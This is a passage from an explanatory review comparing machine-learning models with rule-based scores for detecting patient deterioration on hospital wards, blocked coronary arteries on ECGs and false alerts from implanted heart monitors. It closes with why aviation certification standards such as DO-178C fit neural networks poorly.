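Edelson and colleagues suggest that eCART outperforms the other five scores because its boosted trees can account for how readings combine and because it has dozens of inputs that the others lack. Two of its most heavily weighted inputs, the highest breathing rate and the lowest systolic blood pressure in the past 24 hours, are in none of the other scores. Trends also help distinguish a patient who is getting worse from one whose abnormal readings are long-standing.

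The study by Lashen and colleagues helps separate these explanations, because all its models used the same seven measurements as NEWS. The team trained them on records from a hospital in Abu Dhabi and tested them on 2,548 other stays there. Boosted trees had an AUROC of 0.778 and a neural network 0.756, compared with 0.682 for NEWS. Logistic regression, a simpler learned model that multiplies each reading by a weight and adds the results, had an AUROC of 0.654. Training on local patients gave all the models an advantage over NEWS, but logistic regression still scored lower, which suggests that local data alone were not enough to beat NEWS.

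The likely problem is that many vital signs are dangerous at both extremes. NEWS gives three points for a heart rate of either 40 or 131. Logistic regression on the raw heart rate can only make the predicted risk rise or fall steadily as the heart rate increases. Temperature was the most important input to the boosted trees in Abu Dhabi but had almost no effect in the logistic regression, presumably because fever and low temperature cancelled each other out.

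eCART's history fits this explanation. An earlier version, eCARTv2, used logistic regression, and in Churpek and colleagues' tests its AUROC was barely higher than that of NEWS (0.775 against 0.766). The Epic index may have a similar weakness, but outsiders cannot check because its design is unpublished.

Some of the Epic index's poor results may also come from the way Yale tested it. The Epic scores came from the live system, whereas the researchers calculated eCART and NEWS afterwards from stored records, which can include corrections that staff made later. For eCARTv5, Churpek and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.817 live and 0.825 afterwards. A difference of that size could explain part of the gap between NEWS and the Epic index, but little of the gap between the Epic index and eCART. Edelson and colleagues acknowledge that the Epic index appeared to beat NEWS in two of three earlier studies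 at other universities. It is therefore less certain that NEWS is better than the Epic index than that eCART is better than both.

Edelson and Churpek, who reported that lead, both worked on eCART, and their papers list AgileMD, the company that obtained regulatory clearance for it, among the author affiliations. The finding that a free points table beat two commercial rivals also suits AgileMD. The researchers published detailed results at several thresholds, which makes selective reporting harder, but a comparison by people with no stake in any of the scores would be more convincing.

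### Alarms per true case

Churpek and colleagues tested eCARTv5 on almost 1.8 million past admissions at 21 hospitals that had not supplied its training data. Its AUROC was 0.834, compared with 0.766 for NEWS and 0.704 for MEWS. All three values are lower than those at Yale, at least partly because the Yale team sampled one reading per stay, while Churpek's team counted every reading.

Dividing 1 by the positive predictive value gives the number of alarms for each true one.

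| Score at its high-risk threshold | Positive predictive value | Alarms per true case | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| eCARTv5 | 14.2% | 7.0 | 38.6% |
| MEWS | 10.4% | 9.6 | 22.6% |
| NEWS | 9.9% | 10.1 | 28.0% |

An alarm here means any reading above the threshold, so one patient can account for many of them.

For every 1,000 readings taken in the day before a patient deteriorated, eCARTv5 would flag 386 and, at the stated predictive values, also raise about 2,330 false alarms. MEWS would flag 226 and raise about 1,950 false alarms, while NEWS would flag 280 and raise about 2,550. A ward that replaced MEWS with eCARTv5 at these thresholds would catch many more patients but get more false alarms in total. Replacing NEWS with eCARTv5 would catch more patients with fewer false alarms.

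The team then ran eCARTv5 on 205,946 new admissions at the same hospitals, where its AUROC was 0.828. That is reassuring about the software, but this test, like the Yale study, measured how accurate the predictions were, not how using them affected patients.

### Two British models

In *Performance of machine learning versus the national early warning score*, Watson, Boulitsakis Logothetis and colleagues (2024) report a far larger advantage for machine learning. They used 174,393 emergency admissions at a hospital in Salford and trained a language model on the notes staff type when a patient arrives, along with vital signs, blood tests and other data. The model's average precision, which is the positive predictive value averaged over all levels of sensitivity, was 0.92, compared with 0.12 for NEWS.

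This result probably overstates the model's performance. The inputs include each patient's main diagnosis, and hospitals often assign the final diagnosis code after the patient has gone home or died. If that happened in Salford, the model used information that isn't available when a patient arrives. A version that used only the arrival notes and basic facts such as age scored 0.55, which is a safer estimate and still more than four times the figure for NEWS.

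*A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (Joshi, Wood and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that updates its estimate of a patient's risk as new readings arrive. The model ran on 2,625 live admissions at a hospital in Wigan, with a red alert set at a very high risk and an amber alert at a somewhat lower one.

| Alert | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
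|---|---|---|
| Model, red | 14% | 60% |
| Model, amber | 20% | 45% |
| NEWS2 of 9 or more | 18% | 23% |
| NEWS2 of 7 or more | 38% | 16% |

The paper emphasises that 60 percent of the model's red alerts are right, compared with 16 percent of NEWS2 alarms at the usual threshold. But the red alert misses 86 of every 100 cases, while NEWS2 misses 62. Comparing the amber alert with a NEWS2 score of 9 is fairer because they catch similar shares of cases. In that comparison, the model's alarms are right about twice as often as NEWS2's, rather than four times as often. This ratio is rough because only 86 patients deteriorated in the test.

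Boosted trees did worse than NEWS2 in Wigan, the opposite of the result in Abu Dhabi. The successful survival model is a weighted sum, much like logistic regression, but its inputs include the NEWS2 score and the score's trend. The NEWS2 points table had already converted high and low readings into a measure of danger, and the model could add blood tests and recent changes to it. The model is therefore a hybrid, and the hand-written rules in NEWS2 may explain some of its success over NEWS2 alone.

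### What counts as getting worse

No test confirms that a patient has "deteriorated", whereas doctors can use further tests to confirm a heart attack suspected from an electrocardiogram. Most studies therefore use death or a transfer to intensive care as a substitute, although staff decide who is transferred. Transfers account for about four in five of the events at Yale. In Abu Dhabi, 99 percent of the readings that counted as dangerous came before an admission to intensive care, so the models there learned almost entirely to predict who would be admitted. In Wigan's live test, 60 percent of the events were deaths.

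Doctors often agree not to send very frail patients to intensive care, because it is unlikely to help them. Joshi and colleagues found that greater age and frailty lowered the predicted risk in their model, and they suggest such decisions as one reason. A frail patient and a stronger one could have the same dangerous infection, but only the stronger one might have an event recorded in the next 12 hours. An alarm trained on those records may go off later for the frail patient, even though antibiotics or fluids on the ward might still have helped.

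Existing alarms also affect the records. If a high NEWS score prompts a doctor to move a patient to intensive care, NEWS appears to have predicted the move. If the doctor instead gives treatment that makes the move unnecessary, the warning looks like a false alarm. Edelson and colleagues add that nobody knows how many of the flagged patients the staff were already worried about. A very accurate score could therefore flag only patients the staff already knew were at risk.

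### From one hospital to the next

Learned scores can also reflect local habits. Doctors tend to order a lactate test when they already suspect that a patient is getting worse, so a model can learn to treat the existence of a result as a bad sign. That pattern doesn't help at a hospital that tests everyone. Cummings and colleagues tried to prevent this in their model at the University of Michigan by filling in missing values with statistical estimates. Their model had an AUROC of 0.819 on ordinary patients, compared with 0.763 for the Epic index, but they had trained it on earlier patients at the same hospital.

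The accuracy of points scores also varies between hospitals, even though they don't learn a hospital's habits. In Churpek and colleagues' study, the AUROC of eCARTv5, a machine-learning model, was 0.872 in one health system and 0.807 in another, where nurses apparently recorded breathing rates less often. The AUROC of NEWS, a points score, fell by almost the same amount, from 0.808 to 0.744. Patients whose decline was harder to predict, or poorer records, seem to have lowered the accuracy of both equally.

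The Epic index was less stable at Yale. Its AUROC dropped from 0.856 at its best campus to 0.727 at its worst, where the patients were oldest. NEWS dropped from 0.870 to 0.784 and eCART from 0.931 to 0.866. A hospital that buys a learned score therefore needs to test it on its own patients. This also applies, to a lesser degree, to a points table such as NEWS.

Performance can also change over time. When Joshi and colleagues extended their evaluation by eight months, the red alert's positive predictive value fell from 60 to 39 percent. The value for NEWS2 fell by nearly the same proportion, from 16 to 11 percent. Deterioration was somewhat rarer over the longer period, which lowers the predictive value of any alarm, so the red alert's fall does not necessarily mean that its model had gone out of date.

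### Whether better prediction saved patients

An accurate warning helps only if staff act on it and the treatment works. *A randomized trial of real-time automated clinical deterioration alerts* tested whether alerts helped 571 patients at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis. A computer produced alerts for every patient, but sent only half the patients' alerts to the rapid response team and hid the rest. Among patients whose alerts reached the team, 17.8 percent went to intensive care, compared with 18.2 percent of the others. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, but its results don't suggest a large one.

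The best result so far comes from CONCERN, a learned score based on nurses' behaviour instead of vital signs. Nurses who are uneasy about a patient check more often and write more comments, sometimes before the vital signs change. The model detects those patterns in the records and shows the whole team an hourly risk score. In a trial published in 2025, researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to CONCERN or usual care. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 0.55 percent of patients died in the CONCERN units and 0.95 percent in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. AMIA, the American medical informatics association, reports a 35.6 percent reduction in the risk of death.

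This is strong evidence that a learned alarm can save lives, although death was rare in both groups. If the groups were equal in size, roughly 165 patients died with the alarm and 285 without it. The result also depends on charting habits, so requiring hourly notes for every patient might erase the signal.

The most careful study of the Epic index is *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024), by Gallo and colleagues at Stanford. The system alerted staff only when a patient's score crossed a fixed threshold, so they compared patients just above it with those just below, rather than randomising them. The two groups should be nearly equally ill, so a sudden change in outcomes at the threshold is probably due to the alert and the joint review by nurse and doctor that followed. Among 963 patients near the threshold, the alert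 reduced the combined rate of rapid response calls, moves to intensive care and cardiac arrests by 10.4 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval is 0.8 to 20.1 points, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. Hakimzada, a hospital physician at Mount Sinai in New York, notes that deaths did not fall.

Two before-and-after studies, a weaker design, found larger gains. Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024) reports that non-palliative deaths fell from 2.1 to 1.6 percent after St. Michael's Hospital introduced a learned alarm. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reports that deaths among high-risk patients at 11 New Jersey hospitals fell from 23.1 to 18.6 percent after the hospitals began sending Epic alerts straight to rapid response teams. Adjusting for differences between the patients shrank the reduction in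 the odds of death from about 24 percent to 18 percent. Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues warn in *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system* (2016) that in such studies, the effect of anything else that changed at the same time can be mistaken for the effect of the alarm. The New Jersey hospitals also trained their staff, and a co-author of that study said the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm".

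Deaths are a better measure of these systems than rapid response calls or transfers to intensive care, because a call or transfer may mean either that earlier care failed or that staff stepped in to save the patient. The Stanford study counted fewer calls as a success. In New Jersey, the alerts were meant to increase calls, and the share of high-risk stays with one rose from 25.3 to 37.5 percent. CONCERN's patients were about 25 percent more likely to go to intensive care, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*.

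The control patients in these studies had hidden alerts, received usual care, fell below a threshold, or were earlier patients. None of the studies compared wards using a learned score with wards using a points score. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* contrasts its learned alarm with MEWS, but the control group in its non-randomised study had its alerts withheld. Points scores are not a proven baseline either. Gazmuri, Bieber and colleagues (2025), in *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration*, say that NEWS lacks consistent evidence of better outcomes. The trials support using an alarm with a planned response, but they do not show that the alarm must be learned.

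A direct trial looks feasible. If 2.1 percent of patients die under NEWS, as at Yale, each group would need about 70,000 patients for an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-tenth reduction in deaths. Yale's seven campuses admit enough patients to fill both groups in about two years. Randomising whole wards would require more patients, because those on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes.

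### Alarm fatigue

Staff who answer repeated false alarms start to respond slowly or not at all. This alarm fatigue is the main practical argument for scores with fewer false alarms. The Stanford team told Medical Xpress (2024) that alarm fatigue was a concern with their Epic alerts, because only about 20 percent of the patients the model flagged in past records had deteriorated within 6 to 18 hours.

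A less sensitive alarm can be safer, but only if fatigue is so severe that staff ignore many of the more sensitive alarm's alerts. In Wigan, the red alert catches 14 percent of cases, while a NEWS2 score of 7 catches 38 percent. Even if staff acted on every red alert, they would have to ignore almost two thirds of the NEWS2 alarms before the red alert alone reached more patients in time. Nobody has measured how often staff in Wigan ignore each kind of alert. Joshi and colleagues sensibly propose using their model alongside NEWS2. Clinicians may also trust a model too much. Edelson and colleagues cite an experiment in which clinicians tended to follow a model's advice even when it was biased.

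Hospitals mostly manage alarm fatigue with hand-written rules about when a learned risk score triggers an alert and who receives it. After the Epic index proved oversensitive, RWJBarnabas adjusted its thresholds and sent the alerts to the rapid response team instead of the bedside nurse, according to Becker's Hospital Review. At Duke University's hospitals, a learned model recalculates each patient's risk every 20 minutes and pages staff if it passes a threshold. A fixed rule then blocks further pages about that patient for six hours, according to DIHI, Duke's innovation institute. The rule prevents up to 18 repeat pages, but if staff respond to the first page and find nothing wrong, and the patient suddenly declines an hour later, the system will not page them again for another five hours.

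## Detecting heart attacks and rhythm faults from the electrocardiogram

Unlike deterioration on a ward, a blocked heart artery can be confirmed directly. In coronary angiography, doctors inject dye into the heart's arteries and watch the blood flow on an X-ray. Researchers can therefore compare a hand-written rule for reading the electrocardiogram (ECG) with a neural network trained on confirmed blockages. Implanted heart monitors use both, with a neural network removing false alerts from a fixed detector.

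### The millimetre rule

A standard ECG records the heart's electrical activity from 12 angles, called leads. Each heartbeat produces a sharp spike, a nearly flat stretch called the ST segment, and then a rounded T wave. When a blocked artery deprives part of the heart muscle of blood, the ST segment often rises in the leads that face that part.

The baseline in *International evaluation of an artificial intelligence–powered electrocardiogram model detecting acute coronary occlusion* (Herman, Meyers and colleagues, 2023) is the rule for emergency treatment, which requires a new rise of at least 1 millimetre on the paper (0.1 millivolts) in two adjacent leads. The limits for chest leads V2 and V3 are higher, at 2 mm for men aged 40 or over, 2.5 mm for younger men and 1.5 mm for women. A rise of 1.8 mm in both of these leads therefore meets the rule for a woman but not for a 55-year-old man.

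Doctors call a heart attack that meets the rule a STEMI (ST-elevation myocardial infarction). The patient should go straight to a catheterisation laboratory, where a cardiologist opens the artery. Patients with other heart attacks often wait many hours for angiography.

Some blocked arteries never produce the required rise. None of the 12 leads faces the back of the heart directly, so a blockage there may appear as a dip in the front leads. In the first minutes of a blockage, the only change may be unusually large T waves. A clot can partly dissolve and form again, so the trace may look nearly normal when staff record it. The rule does not apply to patients with a pacemaker rhythm, a thickened heart muscle or a fault called left bundle branch block, because these conditions distort the ST segment even without a blockage.

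The rule also flags people whose arteries are open. Herman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 15 to 25 percent of emergency activations for suspected STEMI turned out to involve another cause or no blockage.

### What a neural network can use instead

Herman and colleagues trained a network on 18,616 ECGs from 10,543 patients with suspected heart attacks or related conditions. The labels came from angiography results and from two specialists in reading ECGs. Powerful Medical, a Slovak company, now sells the network as Queen of Hearts, and the US Food and Drug Administration authorised it in September 2026, according to *FDA clears AI to spot hidden heart attacks* (Yesil, 2026).

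The network receives 2.5 seconds of the trace from each lead. Its first part, with about 60,000 parameters, extracts features from each lead separately. The second part, with about 150,000, combines these features into a number between 0 and 1, and the software reports a blockage if the number exceeds a cut-off.

The network can use the shape of the T wave, a dip in the opposite leads, or several changes that are each too small to meet the rule, because it is not limited to a programmed measurement of the ST segment. Specialists use such signs too, but they are hard to express as thresholds that work for every patient.

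### Four comparisons with the rule or with normal practice

The international evaluation tested the network on past ECGs from 2,222 patients in Belgium and the United States. Doctors who did not know the outcomes judged whether each ECG met the millimetre rule.

*AI-Enabled ECG Analysis Improves Diagnostic Accuracy and Reduces False STEMI Activations* (Herman, Mumma and colleagues, 2026) compared the network's reading of the first ECG with standard triage in 1,032 patients at three American centres whose doctors had activated the emergency team. *An artificial intelligence model for electrocardiogram detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* (Cooper, Genova and colleagues, 2025) analysed 304 activations in Houston and used the traditional criteria as the baseline.

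The largest comparison, *Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction by an Artificial Intelligence* (Lindow, Nyström and colleagues, 2026), covers 24,511 consecutive patients who came to five Swedish emergency departments with chest pain. Software applied the millimetre rule to the same ECGs that the network analysed.

| Patients | Share with a blockage | Network: sensitivity / specificity | Baseline: sensitivity / specificity |
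|---|---|---|---|
| International, suspected heart attack | 21.6% | 80.6% / 93.7% | 32.5% / 97.7% |
| Three US centres, team activated | 58% | 92% / 81% | 71% / 29% |
| Houston, team activated | 61% | 89.2% / 72.9% | 68.3% / 51.7% |
| Sweden, any chest pain | 1.9% | 52% / 99% | 23% / 98% |

(For the three US centres, the specificities come from Cardiovascular Business' *AI dramatically improves the detection of severe heart attacks*, and the second column is the share with a confirmed STEMI.)

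In the international evaluation, the network found many more blockages than the rule but also raised more false alarms, 111 against 41. A lower threshold alone could produce that pattern, so the researchers also tested a higher threshold, chosen to match the rule's specificity. The network then found 322 of the 489 blockages with 45 false alarms, while the rule found 159 with 41. This is strong evidence that the network gets more information from the trace than the rule does.

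In the same check on the Swedish results, the network would have found 278 of 467 blockages with 494 false alarms if its cut-off had been 0.15 instead of the usual 0.5, while the rule found 107 with 504 false alarms. At the usual cut-off, the network found 100 of the 107 blockages that met the rule, so using it alone would have missed the other seven. For one patient whose ECG met the rule, a 62-year-old man with a blockage, the network's output was 0.49, just below the usual cut-off.

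The studies of activations are weaker evidence about false alarms because they included only patients for whom doctors had already called the team. Every patient without a blockage was therefore one the doctors had misjudged. The studies left out the much larger group for whom doctors correctly did not call the team, and the network might have flagged some of them.

Powerful Medical (2025) also reports that the network would have cut false activations at the three US centres from 42 to 8 percent of all 1,032 patients. The 42 percent includes every needless activation, whether it followed the first ECG or a later one. Standard triage's specificity of 29 percent implies that it wrongly flagged about 306 patients, or 30 percent, on the first ECG. It presumably flagged the rest after a later one. On the first ECG alone, the network would therefore have cut false activations from about 30 to 8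 percent, which is still a large reduction.

### Who ran the studies

Most of this evidence comes from people with a financial interest in the network. Robert Herman, first author on both the international evaluation and the study of three US centres, is Powerful Medical's chief medical officer and a shareholder. Stephen Smith and Pendell Meyers, who worked on both studies, are also shareholders. They were the two specialists who labelled some of the training ECGs, and the international evaluation used their readings as its expert baseline. Several of their co-authors on that evaluation worked for the company.

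All three men also helped design and interpret the Swedish study. But doctors in Sweden decided which patients had a blockage before the company ran the network, and the company did not see their decisions. Cooper and colleagues list only Houston affiliations, although two of them also worked on the study of three US centres.

*A deep learning ECG model for identification and localization of occlusion myocardial* (2026), from outside this group, supports the same conclusion. It describes a network trained on 540,372 emergency ECGs with known angiography results and reports an AUROC of at least 0.95 for detecting blocked arteries.

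### Whether better rules would do as well

The millimetre rule is a weak baseline. Lindow and colleagues also tested an extended version with special criteria for pacemaker rhythms, thickened hearts and bundle branch block. It also reads some leads upside down, so that a dip caused by a blockage at the back of the heart counts as a rise. The extended version raised sensitivity from 23 to 41 percent but lowered specificity from 98 to 95 percent. The diagnostic statements of the Glasgow program, a conventional ECG-reading system, had 32 percent sensitivity and 98 percent specificity.

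The extra rules closed over half of the gap in sensitivity but produced more than twice as many false alarms. Each new criterion detects some blockages but also flags some harmless variations, and the network seems to distinguish the two better.

In the international evaluation, the specialists Smith and Meyers did about as well as the network, with a sensitivity of 73.0 percent and a specificity of 95.7 percent. The network therefore may not detect anything that a specialist cannot. Its practical advantage may be that very few emergency departments have such a specialist on duty overnight.

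### Missed blockages per 1,000 patients

In the Swedish departments, 19 of every 1,000 patients (1.9 percent) had a blockage. The table shows the study's results per 1,000 patients. The numbers for the extended rule and the Glasgow program are estimates from rounded percentages.

| Method | Blockages found | Blockages missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millimetre rule | 4 | 15 | 21 |
| Glasgow program | 6 | 13 | 17 |
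| Extended rule | 8 | 11 | 48 |
| Network, usual cut-off | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Network, cut-off of 0.15 | 11 | 8 | 20 |

If staff called the emergency team for every alarm, replacing the millimetre rule with the network would prevent about six missed blockages and 11 needless activations per 1,000 patients. The real reduction in activations would be smaller because doctors already overrule the rule. Lindow and colleagues note that most patients with a false alarm from it did not get emergency treatment. Software also tends to measure a smaller ST rise than people do by hand, so doctors using the rule would probably find more blockages and raise more false alarms.

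More than half of the network's false alarms (133 of 237) came from patients who were having a heart attack without a blocked artery. These patients needed treatment, but not the emergency team.

The percentages from the international evaluation imply different results for the same 1,000 patients, 19 with blockages and 981 without. The network would find 15 blockages and raise about 60 false alarms, while the rule would find 6 and raise about 23. A hospital using the network would therefore find nine more blockages but get about 37 more false alarms, whereas in Sweden the network found more blockages and raised fewer false alarms.

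Part of the difference comes from the cut-off, which was 0.11 in the international evaluation, and part comes from the patients. Many Swedish patients had chest pain for harmless reasons and a normal ECG, which makes false alarms rarer. Swedish ambulance crews also take patients with an obvious STEMI straight to the catheterisation laboratory, bypassing the emergency department. The blockages left for the study were harder to detect, and both methods missed more of them.

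### When the rule defines the disease

A study can't show that a neural network detects heart attacks better than a rule if it uses the same rule to determine which patients had a heart attack. According to Herman and colleagues, many earlier studies had this problem because they used cardiologists' judgement of whether an ECG showed a STEMI as the correct answer.

*OMI/NOMI* reports on 334 heart-attack patients, of whom 143 had both a STEMI and a blocked artery, 98 had a blockage without a STEMI, 20 had a STEMI without a blockage, and 73 had neither. A perfect detector of blocked arteries would flag the first two groups, a total of 241 patients.

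| | STEMI is the correct answer | Blocked artery is the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: sensitivity | 100% | 59% |
| Rule: specificity | 100% | 78% |
| Perfect detector: sensitivity | 88% | 100% |
| Perfect detector: specificity | 43% | 100% |

When scored against STEMI, the perfect detector appears to miss 20 patients and raise 98 false alarms, though all 98 alarms are for real blockages. A network trained on STEMI labels would learn to repeat the rule's mistakes.

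Some of the network's advantage comes from its training target, blocked arteries, rather than from learning itself. *From Electrocardiography to the Catheterization Laboratory* (2026) points out that the millimetre rule was never meant to find blockages without an ST rise. The extended rule is therefore a fairer comparison, and the network outperformed it too.

### When angiography defines the disease

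Angiography is a better standard, but researchers still have to decide what counts as a blockage. Cardiologists grade the flow through an artery from 0 (none) to 3 (normal). An artery may have reopened by the time they look, so Herman and colleagues also counted arteries with grade 2 or 3 flow as blocked if the patient needed urgent treatment. When they counted only grades 0 and 1, the network's sensitivity rose from 80.6 to 87.5 percent and its specificity fell from 93.7 to 86.9 percent, although its outputs were the same.

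The definition of occlusion also changes how common it appears. In *Acute Coronary Occlusion in NSTEMI Patients*, 9.4 percent of patients with a heart attack but no diagnostic ST rise had an artery with no flow. Including arteries with grade 1 flow raised the share to 15.7 percent.

The choice of patients matters at least as much. Only one in ten of the Swedish patients had angiography. For most of the others, the researchers relied on the absence of a heart-attack diagnosis, and for some on the blood level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. A study of only patients who had angiography would leave out nearly everyone whom doctors thought healthy, and so most of the easy cases.

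The accuracy of AI in detecting blocked arteries in patients without an ST rise varies widely between studies. *AI enhanced electrocardiogram for detection of occlusive myocardial infarction* reports a sensitivity of 58 percent and a specificity of 78 percent in 224 high-risk patients. A single-centre study reported in Open Magazine's *New Study Shows Artificial Intelligence Can Identify Heart Attacks Missed by ECG* (2026) found a sensitivity of 77 percent and a specificity of 99 percent, while clinicians identified 42 percent of the blockages.

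### Whether patients live longer

Blockages that the rule misses are dangerous. *From STEMI to occlusion MI* cites a meta-analysis of 40,777 patients whose heart attacks did not meet the rule's criteria. A quarter had a completely blocked artery, and they died at nearly twice the rate of patients with an open artery. Earlier treatment would probably save some of them, but the comparison does not show how many, because the two groups differed in other ways besides the delay in treatment.

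The largest trial, DIFOCCULT-3, enrolled 6,007 patients in Turkey with suspected heart attacks. The organisers randomly assigned cardiologists to one of two approaches, and each patient got the approach of the team on duty. One group of cardiologists followed the usual STEMI rule, and the other looked for blocked arteries using the network, clinical judgement and ultrasound of the heart.

*The new occlusive/non-occlusive MI paradigm to remedy the failure of high risk* (Aslanger and Aggul, 2026) analysed the 4,089 patients without a diagnostic ST rise. The new approach had a sensitivity of 63.7 percent and a specificity of 79.9 percent for blocked arteries, compared with 7.1 and 96.4 percent for guideline criteria for high-risk patients who do not meet the STEMI rule. The trial tested the new approach as a whole, so it cannot separate the network's contribution from that of the ultrasound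 or of doctors who were actively looking for blockages.

Powerful Medical says patients in the new group got treatment up to five hours faster and had better short-term outcomes. The trial's main outcomes are deaths and returns to hospital within a year. The organisers expected those results in 2026 but do not appear to have published them by early December.

A smaller Swiss trial isolates the network's effect better. According to Syfrah (2025), a site that copies trial registrations, the trial will randomly assign 500 patients without a clear STEMI to ECG reading with or without the network, and should finish in September 2027. The researchers will compare each patient in one group with each patient in the other, first on death from heart disease within 30 days, then on how quickly they got treatment, and then on heart damage. If 3 percent died in each group, both patients would survive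 in 94 percent of the pairs, so treatment times and heart damage would decide most of the result. The trial could show that the network speeds up treatment, but is probably too small to show that the network saves lives.

### Filtering alerts from implanted monitors

Patients with unexplained fainting or a suspected irregular heartbeat may have a small monitor implanted under the skin. A fixed detector in the monitor checks for events such as a long pause between beats or atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that can lead to strokes. The monitor sends a recording of each event to a clinic, where staff must read it. Many of the alerts are false, so staff risk alarm fatigue, as they do on hospital wards.

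Manufacturers have added neural networks that screen these recordings before clinicians see them. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow* describes Medtronic's version, which was trained on over a million expert-labelled ECGs. It runs on remote servers and hides from clinicians any recordings it classifies as false. The learned component can therefore overrule the fixed one, which reverses the arrangement in which a fixed guard does the checking.

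| Source | False alerts removed | True alerts lost |
|---|---|---|
| ILR-ECG Analyzer, several kinds of event | 76.0% (215 of 283) | 1.4% (7 of 516) |
| Assert-IQ, atrial fibrillation | 72.6% | None |
| Summary of several manufacturers' studies | 41.6–72.6% | 0.6–4.4% |

The figures come from *Improved diagnostic performance of insertable cardiac monitors by an artificial intelligence-based algorithm*, *Atrial fibrillation detection performance of an insertable cardiac monitor*, and *A Multi-Center Trained Residual Neural Network for Robust Classification of Atrial High-Rate* (2026). The seven true alerts lost in the first study were for fast rhythms from the upper chambers or non-specific abnormalities, not pauses.

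How much work this saves depends on how many alerts are false. Excluding recordings that were only electrical noise, about 65 percent of the alerts in the first study were true, so the filter removed only 28 percent of them. If only 100 of 1,000 alerts were true, a filter with the same error rates would remove 684 false alerts and lose one or two true ones, leaving staff with 315 recordings to read instead of 1,000.

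The filter can only remove alerts, so it cannot recover an event that the detector missed. If the detector catches 99 percent of events and the filter keeps 98.6 percent of those, the combined system catches 97.6 percent. It is therefore safer than the detector alone only if staff respond better to a shorter list of alerts. These studies counted alerts and did not measure strokes or deaths.

The reference standard is less of a problem for atrial fibrillation than for heart attacks, because atrial fibrillation is a pattern of electrical activity, so an expert's reading of the trace is a reasonable definition of it. But a study that reviews only the device's alerts cannot count the events the device missed. The Assert-IQ researchers avoided this problem by having patients also wear a separate recorder.

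An engineer can reduce the number of true alerts lost by accepting the network's answer only when its stated probability is very high and leaving the rest to staff. The 2026 study above tested this on alerts from pacemakers and implanted defibrillators. At a French test hospital, accepting only answers with a probability above 95 percent would have cut the reading work by 92 percent without losing any true alerts.

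## What regulators require of a learned component

Regulators ask the maker of a learned component to show that the system will be safe enough. They seldom ask whether the component is safer than the rules it would replace. In aviation, much of the evidence concerns how engineers developed the software, and neural networks fit badly into this approach. EASA, the European aviation regulator, is writing additional requirements for them and does not yet accept them where a failure could have the worst consequences.

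### How airborne software gets approved

Engineers first work out what would happen if any one of an aircraft's functions failed. The severity of the worst outcome determines the software's level. DO-178C, the airborne software standard that both EASA and its American counterpart, the FAA, accept, specifies the work required at each level.

| Worst effect of a failure | Software level | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | What the tests must exercise |
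|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | A | 10⁻⁹ | Every condition, shown to change the result by itself |
| Hazardous, such as a few deaths or serious injuries | B | 10⁻⁷ | Every outcome of every decision |
| Major, such as a much higher workload for the crew | C | 10⁻⁵ | Every statement |
| Minor | D | 10⁻³ | No set share of the code |

The rates apply to failures of the function from any cause. DO-178C does not assign a failure rate to software; its "level A" describes how rigorously engineers developed a program.

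At level A, engineers link each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. Suppose the spoilers, panels on the wings that help an aircraft stop after landing, may open only if the wheels are on the ground and either the throttle is at idle or reverse thrust is on. A reviewer can find the line of code that does this. The three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough to show that each condition matters:

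| Wheels on ground | Throttle at idle | Reverse thrust | Spoilers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Open |
| No | Yes | No | Closed |
| Yes | No | No | Closed |
| Yes | No | Yes | Open |

If the tests for all the requirements never run some of the code, either a test is missing or that code does something no requirement calls for.

### Where a neural network breaks the chain

As with Boeing's taxiing network, nothing in a neural network's code corresponds to a requirement. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that code coverage also stops being informative. A network's code mostly multiplies and adds, and every input runs nearly all of it, so a single test can reach 100 percent coverage without revealing any unwanted behaviour.

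The network generally gives similar outputs for similar inputs, but its logic comes from correlations in the training data, some of which are accidental. The National Academies report mentions a network that relied on snow in the background to tell bears from dogs. That network could pass any number of tests on photographs with the same pattern.

Installing a network in an aircraft adds another risk. Engineers train it on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a much smaller one, and the conversion can subtly change its outputs.

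### Why more testing cannot fill the gap

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) and *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explain why engineers can't simply test a program until they know it meets the 10⁻⁹ target.

Engineers would need about three billion hours of testing without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that a program's failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour, according to the zero-failure calculation used for robotaxi deaths. A thousand test computers running day and night would take over 340 years. If the program failed and engineers repaired it, they would have to start again because the repaired program would be a new one.

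Littlewood and Strigini approach the problem from the other direction, asking what a quiet test period says about the future. If engineers begin with no opinion about the failure rate and then see t hours without a failure, the chance of another x hours without one is:

t / (t + x)

The formula is derived by weighting each possible failure rate r by e^(−rt), the chance of t failure-free hours at that rate, and then averaging e^(−rx), the chance of x more, with those weights. When x equals t, this gives the even odds that Bloomfield and Rushby describe. After 10,000 failure-free hours, the chance of a billion more is about 1 in 100,000.

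Running several programs and taking a vote does not avoid this problem. If three programs each fail in one hour out of 10,000 and fail independently, two will fail in the same hour only about three times in 100 million hours. But in experiments, separately written programs failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. Butler and Finelli add that confirming independence to the necessary degree would take as much testing as measuring the whole system. The same objection applies to a network and its guard.

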